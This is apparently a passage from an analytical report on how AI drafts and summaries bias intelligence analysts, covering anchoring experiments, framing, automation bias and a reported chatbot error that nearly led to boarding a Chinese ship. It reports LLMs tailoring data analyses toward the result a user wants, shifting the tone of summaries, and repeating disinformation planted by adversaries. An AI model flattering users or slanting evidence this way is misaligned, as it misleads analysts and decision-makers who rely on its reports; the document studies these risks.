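(1/a²) / (1/s² + 1/r² + 1/a²)

With r = 10, a = 15 and s = 25 percentage points, that weight is 0.28. The AI's figure helps to predict the second reading because both depend on what is in the image. If time pressure makes the readings noisier and r rises to 12, the weight rises to 0.34, even though the pathologist still ignores the AI. These values are invented, but if the first set were right, a measured weight of 0.44 would correspond to a real one of about 0.23.

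The reliance scale has a similar fault, since it ignores the direction of the change. A participant who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and then says 20% scores 0.25 despite moving away from the AI's estimate. Time pressure raised the average score from 0.48 to 0.54, but less consistent answers could have contributed to the increase.

The participants probably used the AI, and may have used it more when they were short of time. The experiment can't show whether they used it too much. It also involved a visual quantity that someone can check by counting cells, whereas an analyst has no such way to check the probability that A will attack.

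### Experiments on intelligence analysts

The most relevant experiments on analysts predate LLMs. *Anchoring Effect as a Fundamental Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (Yoffe and Matania, 2011), a Tel Aviv University study, reports six experiments in which Israeli participants received questionnaires with eight to eleven invented intelligence reports and made an estimate. Two experiments used intelligence analysts, two used cadets training as intelligence officers, and two used students. The last column of the table gives the anchoring index calculated from the average estimates, with the midpoint of each range as the anchor in the fifth experiment.

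| Participants | Source of the anchor | Anchors | Average estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 students | Wording of the question | 20,000 or 200,000 troops | 28,000 and 196,000 | 0.93 |
| 31 students | Wording of the question | "days" or "weeks" | 3.6 and 9.3 days | – |
| 47 cadets | Wording of the question | "days" or "weeks" | 4.7 and 14.0 days | – |
| 37 analysts | Colleagues' estimate | 3 or 18 months | 4.9 and 14.4 months | 0.64 |
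| 52 cadets | Colleagues' range | 1–6 or 12–18 months | 3.2 and 13.3 months | 0.88 |
| 33 analysts | Unreliable agent | 20,000 or 200,000 troops | 12,000 and 112,000 | 0.56 |

The experiment with 37 analysts closely resembles the review of an AI draft. The analysts read ten reports about Georgia's purchase of anti-tank missiles and had to judge when the missiles would be ready for use. They then learned that a group of assessors had read the same reports and estimated 3 months or, in the other version, 18 months. Yoffe and Matania asked whether this estimate seemed right, and asked only those who disagreed for a different figure. At least half of the analysts in the 3-month group answered 3 months or less.

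Some of this influence was reasonable. A group's judgement has value even when it rests on the same reports, because several people are less likely than one to misread them. Agreeing was also easiest, since it required no new number. Still, professional analysts who read the same reports gave estimates almost ten months apart, depending on which figure they saw. A reviewer who receives an AI's conclusion along with the evidence could depend on that conclusion just as much.

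The experiment with the unreliable agent comes closer to a test of pure anchoring. One report, from an agent called Z, said that North Korea's leader had ordered troops at the border increased to either 20,000 or 200,000, depending on which version the analyst read. The analysts later learned that Z had failed a polygraph test and had lied to his handlers in the past, and that they should treat his reports with great caution. The average estimate was still nine times higher among analysts who had seen the larger number. Even an unreliable source can inform people who know little about the North Korean army, so this result does not completely isolate anchoring.

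Yoffe and Matania chose unfamiliar countries so that differences in prior knowledge would not affect the results. An analyst who has covered a country for ten years starts with a firmer estimate and might shift less toward an anchor. The wording of some questions also exaggerated the effect. People who had to answer in weeks could not easily say "two days", and many gave whole numbers of weeks. Only 11 of the 52 cadets who saw a range answered outside it, but the question had asked them for a more precise estimate than the range. The reporting is also flawed, because the statistical test given for the first experiment is identical to the one for the second and does not fit a sample of 54.

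The experiments with "days" and "weeks" also provide some evidence on selective recall. Yoffe and Matania asked participants which reports had helped them estimate when a terrorist cell would be ready to attack. One report was an intercepted call about a delivery of drones the next day. Among the students, it received 12 of the 15 mentions in the "days" group and 6 of 16 in the "weeks" group. Among the cadets, it received 15 of 31 and 9 of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The anchor may have changed which evidence the students thought important, but the cadets, who had intelligence training, did not clearly show the same pattern.

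No published experiment seems to have shown intelligence analysts random estimates from an LLM.

### Before, during or after the analyst's own reading

Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010), in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, describe a tendency to give the first few sources more weight than later ones. They point out that this is particularly harmful when a situation is changing, because the earliest information is the most likely to be out of date. An analyst who reads Monday's AI summary before Thursday's reports could likewise give the older summary more weight.

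In *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Profeti and Pinzauti varied when people saw an AI-generated summary. Their 36 participants read short factual articles, and those in the AI group saw a summary before one article, alongside another and after a third, in random order. The summaries helped people recognise correct answers in a multiple-choice test but did not improve unprompted recall. The benefit was largest when the summary came first, and timing mainly affected memory for the content that the summary covered. Summaries in separate bullet points raised the odds of accepting a plausible false answer almost sixfold compared with summaries in a single paragraph, although an estimate from so few people is very imprecise.

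Profeti and Pinzauti recommend using AI early to frame a problem. That may be good advice for remembering what the summary covers, but an analyst also needs to notice what it leaves out. The experiment tested memory, not estimation, so it cannot show whether an early summary would shift a forecast. At most, it makes the selective-recall explanation somewhat more plausible for summaries that analysts read first.

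Reading the evidence first may not be enough to prevent anchoring. The analysts in the missile experiment had read all ten reports before they saw their colleagues' figure, but they had not written down their own estimates. The pathologists had recorded their own estimates, but at least two weeks before they saw the AI's. Neither experiment compared different orders of these steps, so they don't show how much it would help an analyst to write down an estimate just before opening the AI draft.

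### Hard cases

An AI draft may conclude that "A is preparing an attack" without giving a number. Yoffe and Matania think that similar cases in the history of intelligence failures may have more to do with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, than with anchoring. Other writers had blamed anchoring for Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 attack and for the mistaken American belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Yoffe and Matania object that these were yes-or-no questions and that the starting points were not arbitrary, since Iraq had possessed chemical weapons a decade earlier.

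Researchers can still look for anchoring if the conclusion uses estimative language. They could give half the readers a draft that uses "likely" and the other half a draft that uses "unlikely", then ask everyone for a probability. The midpoints of the official ranges for these words are 67.5% and 32.5%, which are 35 points apart, so a 14-point gap between the two groups would give an index of 14/35 = 0.40. But readers may not have the midpoints in mind, so the gap is safer to report than the index.

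A headline judgement raises a different difficulty because it usually comes with reasons. If some analysts read a case for 70% and others read a case for 30%, their own estimates will differ partly because of the arguments. To isolate the effect of the number, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the text the same. At least one of the numbers will then fit the text badly, and careful readers may discount it. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much a number influences readers when the argument supports it.

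The hardest case is an analyst's own earlier draft. Suppose an analyst reached an assessment of 61% for country A with the AI's help and has to update it three months later. It makes sense to start from 61%, because the figure sums up the older evidence. It becomes an anchor if the new reports justify 35% and the analyst stops at 50%. Officers in one military intelligence service, who were required to start from recent assessments, were reluctant to lower an earlier threat level.

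The analyst might also give the old draft and the new reports to an LLM, which returns 60%. The prompt included the old figure of 61%, so the LLM's estimate is not the independent support it appears to be. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influence LLMs that grade answers, in a design where some of those scores were random. The agency could delete the 61% before the LLM reads the draft, but the remaining argument was written to support that figure.

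## How AI summaries frame the evidence

An AI summary can change an analyst's judgement even if it contains no estimate. The LLM has to choose its wording and leave out some facts, and either can steer the analyst towards a conclusion. This framing is harder to notice than a number at the top of a draft, because every sentence in the summary may be true.

### Equivalent wordings, selected facts and errors

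Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in logically equivalent words that lead to different judgements. In the best-known demonstration, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a safe programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Some participants read that the safe programme will save 200 people, while others read that it will let 400 people die, which is the same outcome. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) recounts that people who read about lives saved tend to choose the safe programme, and people who read about deaths tend to gamble.

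Experience in intelligence work may not protect people from this effect. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* describes a study in which intelligence agents, college students and older adults answered 30 problems of this type in both wordings. The wording affected the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were more confident. The researchers had predicted this result on the theory that experience makes people rely more on intuition. According to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2013), the study included only 36 agents, all from one unnamed federal agency. It is unclear whether any were analysts, and choosing between two programmes differs from estimating the probability of an attack.

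It can be reasonable to respond differently to two wordings of the same fact. A colleague who writes "400 people will die" may be hinting that the programme is a bad one. The wording is a less reliable hint when an LLM wrote the sentence, because the LLM may have copied it from a source or picked it partly by chance.

Emphasis framing means changing a reader's judgement by choosing which true facts to include, stress or put first. Two summaries that select different facts give their readers different information, so those readers can reach different judgements without reasoning badly. Readers err when they treat either summary as a fair picture of all the evidence.

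A factual error is a statement that contradicts the sources or goes further than they do. Errors are the easiest of the three problems to find because a reviewer can compare each sentence with its source.

| Problem | What the reports contain | What the summary contains | Would a check of each sentence find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | "a 30% chance that A will attack" | "a 70% chance that A will not attack" | No |
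| Emphasis framing | Evidence for and against an attack | Only the evidence for an attack | No |
| Factual error | "the troops may stay" | "the troops will stay" | Yes |

### Two true summaries of the same reports

Suppose that the analyst who covers country A has these five invented reports on troop movements:

| Date | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Satellite image | A brigade with 80 tanks is at a training area 30 km from the border with B. There were 50 tanks there at the same time last year. |
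| 4 June | Intercepted order | A second brigade must reach the training area by rail by 10 June. |
| 5 June | Source in A's defence ministry, right about half the time in the past | A colleague told the source that both brigades will stay after the exercise if talks with B fail. |
| 6 June | Local newspaper | The army's annual exercise at the training area runs from 12 to 26 June. |
| 8 June | Satellite image | The bridging equipment that the army would need to cross the border river is still in a depot 400 km away. |

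An LLM could write this threat summary:

> Country A is building up armour near its border with country B. It has 80 tanks 30 km from the border, up from 50 a year ago, and has ordered a second brigade to join them by 10 June. A defence ministry source reports that the troops will stay if talks with B fail.

It could also write this exercise summary:

> Country A is preparing for its annual exercise, which runs from 12 to 26 June. Two brigades are gathering at the training area, one of them by rail. The equipment that A's army would need to cross the border river is still in a depot 400 km away.

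Both summaries are true. An analyst who read only the threat summary might put the probability of an attack at 50% ("roughly even chance"), while one who read only the exercise summary might put it at 10% ("very unlikely"). An analyst who read all five reports might put it at 25%.

The two summaries also differ in their narrative framing, the choice of actors, causes and sequence that turns separate reports into a story. The threat summary is about a government in a dispute with its neighbour, and moves from a growing force to the possible failure of talks. The exercise summary is about an army following its calendar, and ends with the equipment the army lacks. None of the five reports explains why the second brigade received its order, so readers are likely to infer the reason from the story around it.

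The tanks take up the most space in the threat summary but have little diagnosticity, Heuer's term for how well evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. The report on the bridging equipment is much harder to reconcile with an attack in the next few days, so adding it would improve the summary more than any change of tone.

Researchers could measure the slant of a summary by giving it to one random group of analysts, giving all the reports to another, and comparing the two groups' average estimates. In the example, the threat summary raises the average estimate by 25 percentage points and the exercise summary lowers it by 15. This method doesn't require knowing what actually happened, but it assumes that analysts who read all the reports weigh them sensibly.

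### Lost caveats and estimative words

The threat summary leaves out the ministry source's poor record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the analyst puts the probability that the brigades will stay after the exercise at 25% before seeing the source's report, and the source is right with probability r whether or not they will stay. Then

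odds after the report = odds before × r / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 and the estimate stays at 25%. A reader who sees only "a defence ministry source reports" might assume that such a source is right 80% of the time. The multiplier is then 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds from 1/3 to 4/3 and the estimate to 57%. Without the caveat, the judgement goes from "unlikely" to "likely". The summary also omits that the source heard the claim from a colleague, and second-hand information should make the reader more cautious.

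An LLM makes a different kind of mistake, a factual error, when it drops an estimative word such as "likely". Suppose an earlier assessment judged that the second brigade was likely to bring live ammunition and likely to have orders for the period after the exercise. If each judgement has a 70% probability and they are independent, the probability that both are true is 49%. A summary that reads "the brigade will bring live ammunition and has orders for the period after the exercise" presents a roughly even chance as a certainty. The summary is wrong even if both claims turn out to be true, because the assessment did not support that much confidence.

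Replacing one hedge with another can also lose information. The official scale assigns a probability range to "almost certain" but not to "could." An analyst who reads that the brigade "could" bring live ammunition can't tell whether the original author thought this nearly certain or barely possible.

### How often AI summaries change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured one type of framing change by having LLMs summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a framing change when the two labels differed, which happened for 26.42% of summaries on average.

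The models differ widely, which the average does not show. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered four of them and gave an average of 21.86%. Alessa and colleagues added the other two, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, after reviewers asked for them.

| Model | Interviews with a changed label | Reviews with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
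| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.9% | 26.5% |

All six models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so an agency can't infer from the figures how often a current model would change the tone. The figures are also no reason to assume that newer models change it less often, since the two newest in the table had the highest rates for interviews.

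Few of the changes were complete reversals. In the four-model results, summaries changed positive to negative or negative to positive in at most 0.8% of interviews and 4.0% of reviews. The LLMs often made strong opinions sound milder. The most common change was from negative to neutral in interviews and from positive to neutral in reviews.

Some of the changes may be labelling mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings for 92% of the 500 reviews that Alessa and colleagues checked. If it mislabels 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, the labels will differ in about 15% of cases even when no summary changes the tone. That is as high as the rate of tone changes measured for reviews in two of the models. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because the model is likely to mislabel a text and its summary in the same way. Even so, the 26% is better read as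 an upper estimate of the share of misleading summaries.

One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use LLMs at a scale where human summarisers are not feasible, so the question is whether the LLMs' changes are acceptable. That reply is less convincing for an intelligence agency, which could ask an analyst to write the summary.

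Tone is also a poor guide to what matters in an assessment. GPT-4o-mini might well give the threat summary and all five reports on country A the same label, "negative", even though the summary omits the best evidence against an attack. A study of intelligence summaries would need to track source caveats, estimative words and diagnostic reports.

Alessa and colleagues came closer to measuring emphasis with a second test. They split each original into three equal parts and scored how similar each part was in meaning to the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin. The margin was arbitrary, and some texts put their main points first, but the result suggests that the order in which an agency's software feeds reports to an LLM could affect which ones the summary includes.

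### The purchase experiment

To test whether changes in tone affect decisions, the same researchers had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

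The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, and news reports repeated the phrase. But 32 is the difference in percentage points. The increase is about 60% relative to the 52% who would have bought the product after reading the original.

The researchers chose the examples deliberately. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that they picked reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, while UC San Diego referred to extreme changes in framing. Alessa and colleagues gave the most exact description, telling peer reviewers that they used summaries in which the LLM had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

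In the four-model results, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that direction. If each of those summaries raised the purchase rate by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. The more common change, from positive to neutral, would probably reduce purchases.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers reported a chi-squared statistic of 78, which implies roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. The test treats all of these decisions as independent, but decisions by the same person are related because some people are generally more willing to buy things than others.

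Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that when people cannot see a source, they act on a summary that misrepresents it. This is arguably an effect of error more than of framing, since readers come away with the wrong idea of what the reviewer thought. An analyst who reads a digest of sixty reports without opening any of them would be equally exposed to such errors, though the stakes and the analyst's training might lead to more checking.

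### One-sided summaries beside the full evidence

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a summary still has an effect when the evidence is on the same page. In a preregistered experiment, 2,004 US adults looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write each summary from the twelve results alone and to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

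Participants then rated the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for policies to restrict it. The table shows how many standard deviations their answers shifted towards the summary's position, compared with those of people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
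| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

These effects are small. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations, a little under 0.4 points on the six-point attitude scale, puts the average reader of the summary ahead of about 60% of the people who didn't see one. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

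Everyone had access to the same facts, so the experiment comes close to the relevance test. But part of the shift has a reasonable explanation, since a summary normally reflects the balance of what it summarises and readers had no reason to suspect that the researchers had deliberately skewed this one. Participants with a summary also spent no longer on the page than those without, so they may have read fewer of the results.

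Xu and colleagues found that benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the subject, but they did not find this pattern for harm summaries. Long experience of country A might therefore help an analyst resist a one-sided summary, as it might with an anchor. The typical participant finished the whole survey in under five minutes and could not open any of the results, whereas analysts can open the reports and many have longer to decide.

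### Gain and loss wording in AI advice

The wording of a source can also influence the LLM before the analyst reads anything. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each prompt gave either the probability of success (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the equivalent probability of not succeeding. Seven LLMs then said whether the person should go ahead, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

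The answer changed with the wording in 32.41% of 6,644 groups. A group is one decision at one probability given to one model. Of these changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain". Direct switches between "yes" and "no" occurred in 0.63% of all groups. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the success wording to "no" with the failure wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two changes made up 92% of the total, and in both the failure wording made the advice more cautious.

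GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive, with changes in 63% of groups. The other six models ranged from 22% to 33%. To see how much of the variation was due to chance, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with three models and 32 of the decisions, asking each question three times. Answers differed in about 7% of comparisons between identical prompts and about 34% of comparisons between equivalent prompts with different wording.

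The smaller test also included two remedies. Restating the probabilities in a standard form that always gave both numbers, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, cut the share of matched pairs with different answers from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the same as the rate for identical prompts. An instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced the share only to 22.83%.

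The study measured the LLMs' advice, not whether it changed anyone's decision. Three people who rated a sample of the answers found that the failure wording made the action sound riskier, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. An LLM that gives the same advice under both wordings can also be wrong both times. For an analyst, the shift between "uncertain" and a definite answer could still matter a great deal. An LLM might draft a warning if it reads "a 40% chance that the ceasefire will not hold", but report that the evidence is unclear if it reads "a 60% chance that it will hold".

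More detail may weaken the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six LLMs choices similar to the disease problem. The LLMs chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses rather than gains. After they read two short cards of information about the options, the gap fell to between 2 and 44 points. It then grew again in two models as they read more cards. Most of the cards contained reasons to avoid the gamble, so the gap may have narrowed partly because of what the cards said.

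The researchers gave the same cards to 198 students. Decisions made after reading at most one card differed by 19 points between the gain and loss problems, with no clear difference after more reading. But the students chose how much to read, and they saw different topics in the two wordings, so the experiment can't show that reading the underlying reports would protect an analyst from the framing of a summary.

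### Slant from the model itself

An LLM's output can be slanted even when nobody has asked for a slant, because the text and ratings it was trained on can contain political or cultural preferences. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studies such flaws in a programme called BENGAL.

The best evidence that these tendencies affect readers comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,912 US participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. They read either text from Wikipedia or a GPT-4o summary, which was either a default version or one with a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers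 scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions half as far as the ones with a deliberate liberal slant. The effect was small and not statistically significant when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts can lead to different opinions, but it can't establish which of them is slanted, because Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard. It covers only two events and one model, although Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave a similar slant to its accounts of other protests and riots.

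In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but suggests that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The study did not test this, but it is plausible for analysts who use the same LLM every day, because a consistent bias does not average out over many summaries as random errors would. For instance, an LLM trained mostly on English-language news might regularly describe one country's exercises as threats and another's as routine.

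Unlike an opinion about strikes, a forecast of whether A will attack can be right or wrong, and analysts have to defend their judgements with evidence. A model may have more influence in a conversation than through a single text. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that people who talked with a politically slanted model moved towards its opinions and decisions. None of these experiments tested whether a model's slant changes a trained analyst's probability estimate.

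### Slant from the analyst's question

Analysts can slant a summary by how they word the request. Because of confirmation bias, an analyst who suspects an attack may ask an LLM for "signs that A is preparing to attack". LLMs also tend to give the answers that users seem to want, which is called sycophancy. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Together, confirmation bias and sycophancy can produce a summary that confirms the analyst's view and looks like a second opinion.

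Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a user's goal changes an LLM's analysis of data. They created price records for 50 invented hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and set the mergers to raise prices by about 4.17% on average by the end of the period. They gave the same data to 14 LLMs with one of three requests, in which the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they don't. They repeated each combination of LLM and request up to 30 times, then ran everything again with the hospitals relabelled as shops, producing 2,160 answers in total.

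The LLMs' conclusions tended to move towards the result the user wanted. The models that did best with the neutral request generally gave a larger estimate to a user who wanted to show an increase and a smaller one to a user who wanted to show no increase. The drop was especially large in four of the newest models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Some models also changed their statistical methods to suit the request. Allen and Peterson conclude that the models most likely to be right when asked neutrally are often the most easily influenced by what the user wants. They suggest that a model has more opportunities to produce the desired result if it can identify both that result and several defensible ways to analyse the data.

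That conclusion depends partly on the measure of stability, which is the fall in each hospital department's estimate divided by the estimate from the neutral request. The mergers had no effect in three of the six departments, so an accurate model's neutral estimates there should be close to zero. Moving from a tiny estimate to exactly zero then counts as a 100% fall, which could make accurate models look less stable than they are. But the overall estimates and a separate score for the quality of the analysis also got worse under pressure, so the choice of measure does not fully account for the main finding.

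A more basic objection is that "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" could be a request for the best case for one side. An analyst may have good reasons to ask for that, such as testing a favoured hypothesis. Allen and Peterson reply that an LLM can present findings sympathetically without changing them. Their argument is persuasive for a numerical estimate from fixed data, but less clearly so for a summary of reports, which is mostly a matter of choosing what to include. One-sided answers become a problem when the analyst forgets how one-sided the question was, or passes the text to a colleague who never saw the question.

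Echoed answers also distort the weight analysts give to the AI. Suppose an analyst believes the probability of an attack is 70% and reveals this in the question. The LLM would have answered 40% to a neutral question, but it moves halfway towards the analyst's view and answers 55%. The analyst averages the two figures and settles on 62.5%, whereas an average with the neutral answer would have been 55%. The LLM's neutral answer therefore has a quarter of the weight in the final estimate, rather than the half the analyst thinks it has.

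Allen and Peterson's study had no human participants, and analysing a table of prices is different from reading intelligence reports. But an agency could easily adapt their method. It could give an LLM the same sixty reports three times, once with a neutral question, once with a request to show that A will attack and once with a request to show that it won't, and then compare which reports appear in each summary.

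### Slant from planted material

An adversary can influence AI summaries by publishing false or one-sided material that an LLM later repeats. Intelligence services have long dealt with forged documents and sources who lie. LLMs add a new difficulty because they can blend planted and genuine material into one fluent paragraph, and the analyst may not see where each claim came from.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin disinformation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of sites, about 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argued that chatbots mostly use such sites when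 there is little reliable material on a subject, and that the references are weak evidence that anyone has succeeded in manipulating the chatbots.

The two studies used different prompts, which probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for content that promoted them. Ordinary users should therefore not expect a rate as high as its 33%. The lower figure may not apply to analysts either, since they often ask about obscure places and recent events on which reliable sources are scarce. Both studies tested public chatbots from 2025, and the risks would be different for an LLM that can read only an agency's own reports.

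To have an effect, a planted claim also has to change the reader's mind. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues and Shu and colleagues, deliberately slanted summaries moved opinions by about 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations. If a planted claim shifted the opinions of readers who saw it by 0.25 standard deviations, the average effect across all readers would be about 0.01 standard deviations if the claim appeared in 5% of answers, and about 0.08 if it appeared in 33%. These estimates are rough because a false claim may persuade people more or less than a one-sided selection of true ones.

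Even if the average is small, there could still be a serious failure on a single question. In the country A example, the location of the bridging equipment is the best evidence against an imminent attack. One false report that the equipment had left its depot could change the assessment, even if the LLM handled every other report correctly.

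## Automation bias and unchecked AI output

An AI summary may repeat a false report that country A's bridging equipment has left its depot. An analyst can catch the mistake by checking the latest satellite image, which shows the equipment still there. Relying on the summary instead is an example of automation bias, and an analyst who does so will pass the mistake on. In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake in an intelligence report had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

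### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Kahn and colleagues define in their study of West Point cadets. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong automated output, and an omission error when they miss something because the automation did not flag it. The analyst who covers country A makes a commission error by repeating the summary's false claim about the bridging equipment, and an omission error by never opening the report about officers' leave because an AI tool ranked it near the bottom of the pile.

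*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives a military example of commission errors. In 2003, three people died in two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles. The automated system made mistakes tracking and identifying aircraft, and the crews' established practice was to default to its settings.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor an automated system too little to notice when it fails. The standard review of both problems, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. An analyst who leaves an AI alert tool running while writing an urgent assessment might not notice that it stopped receiving new images two days ago. The review also concluded that both experts and novices are prone to complacency and automation bias, and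 that both problems depend partly on attention.

Some definitions of automation bias stress the failure to check a system's output, while others stress how much a person relies on it. Horowitz and Kahn use the second kind, and count reliance as automation bias when it exceeds what the system's reliability justifies. Under that definition, a person can leave a task to a computer without showing automation bias. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed to leave the controls to a computer during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

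An analyst can also be right to skip a check if the system has a good record on the same task and a mistake would do little harm. A flight computer has such a record because it does one narrow job that engineers have tested many times, but an LLM answering a new question about a ship's cargo has no comparable record.

### How automation bias differs from anchoring

Anchoring distorts an analyst's own estimate, while automation bias leads the analyst to skip some of the work of making one. Suppose an analyst has sixty reports and an AI draft that gives an estimate of 70%. An analyst who reads all the reports but stays too close to 70% has anchored, whereas copying the figure without opening a report is automation bias, because the analyst has made no estimate to adjust.

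An analyst who trusts an AI draft enough to read only ten of the sixty reports behind it, and then lowers its 70% estimate to 60%, has skipped most of the checking and may also have anchored on the draft's number. The final estimate doesn't show how much each problem contributed. A record of which reports the analyst opened would help, although people can open a report without reading it carefully.

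### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

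The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts how the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the standard intelligence report format.

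Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation did not go ahead. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the paragraphs in which CNN sets out how many of its anonymous sources support each claim:

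| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | One of those two and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

Some retellings are less careful. For example, ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes all of these preparations to four sources, though it also notes that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The story relies entirely on CNN's anonymous sources, since the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that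 US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, also gave no immediate comment.

### Whether the ship case was automation bias

The analyst passed on a wrong automated output, and the military prepared to act on it. That fits the definition of a commission error. It may also have been automation bias, but that depends on what the analyst did between reading the chatbot's answer and sending the report, which remains unclear.

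The analyst may have copied the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest, which would be automation bias. Or the analyst may have checked the manifest and misread an ambiguous entry the same way the chatbot did. A colleague working without AI could have made that mistake. It would also matter whether the chatbot's answer included source links or caveats, and how much time the analyst had. The first explanation seems more likely because officials found the mistake soon after they looked closely, but they may have had information that the analyst lacked.

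The officials who planned the operation, by contrast, apparently did not know at first that AI had helped to write the report, so automation can't have been their reason for trusting it. Schuler suggests that the standard format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. When a person writes such a report, the format is some evidence that a trained analyst has worked through the material, but AI can produce the format without that work.

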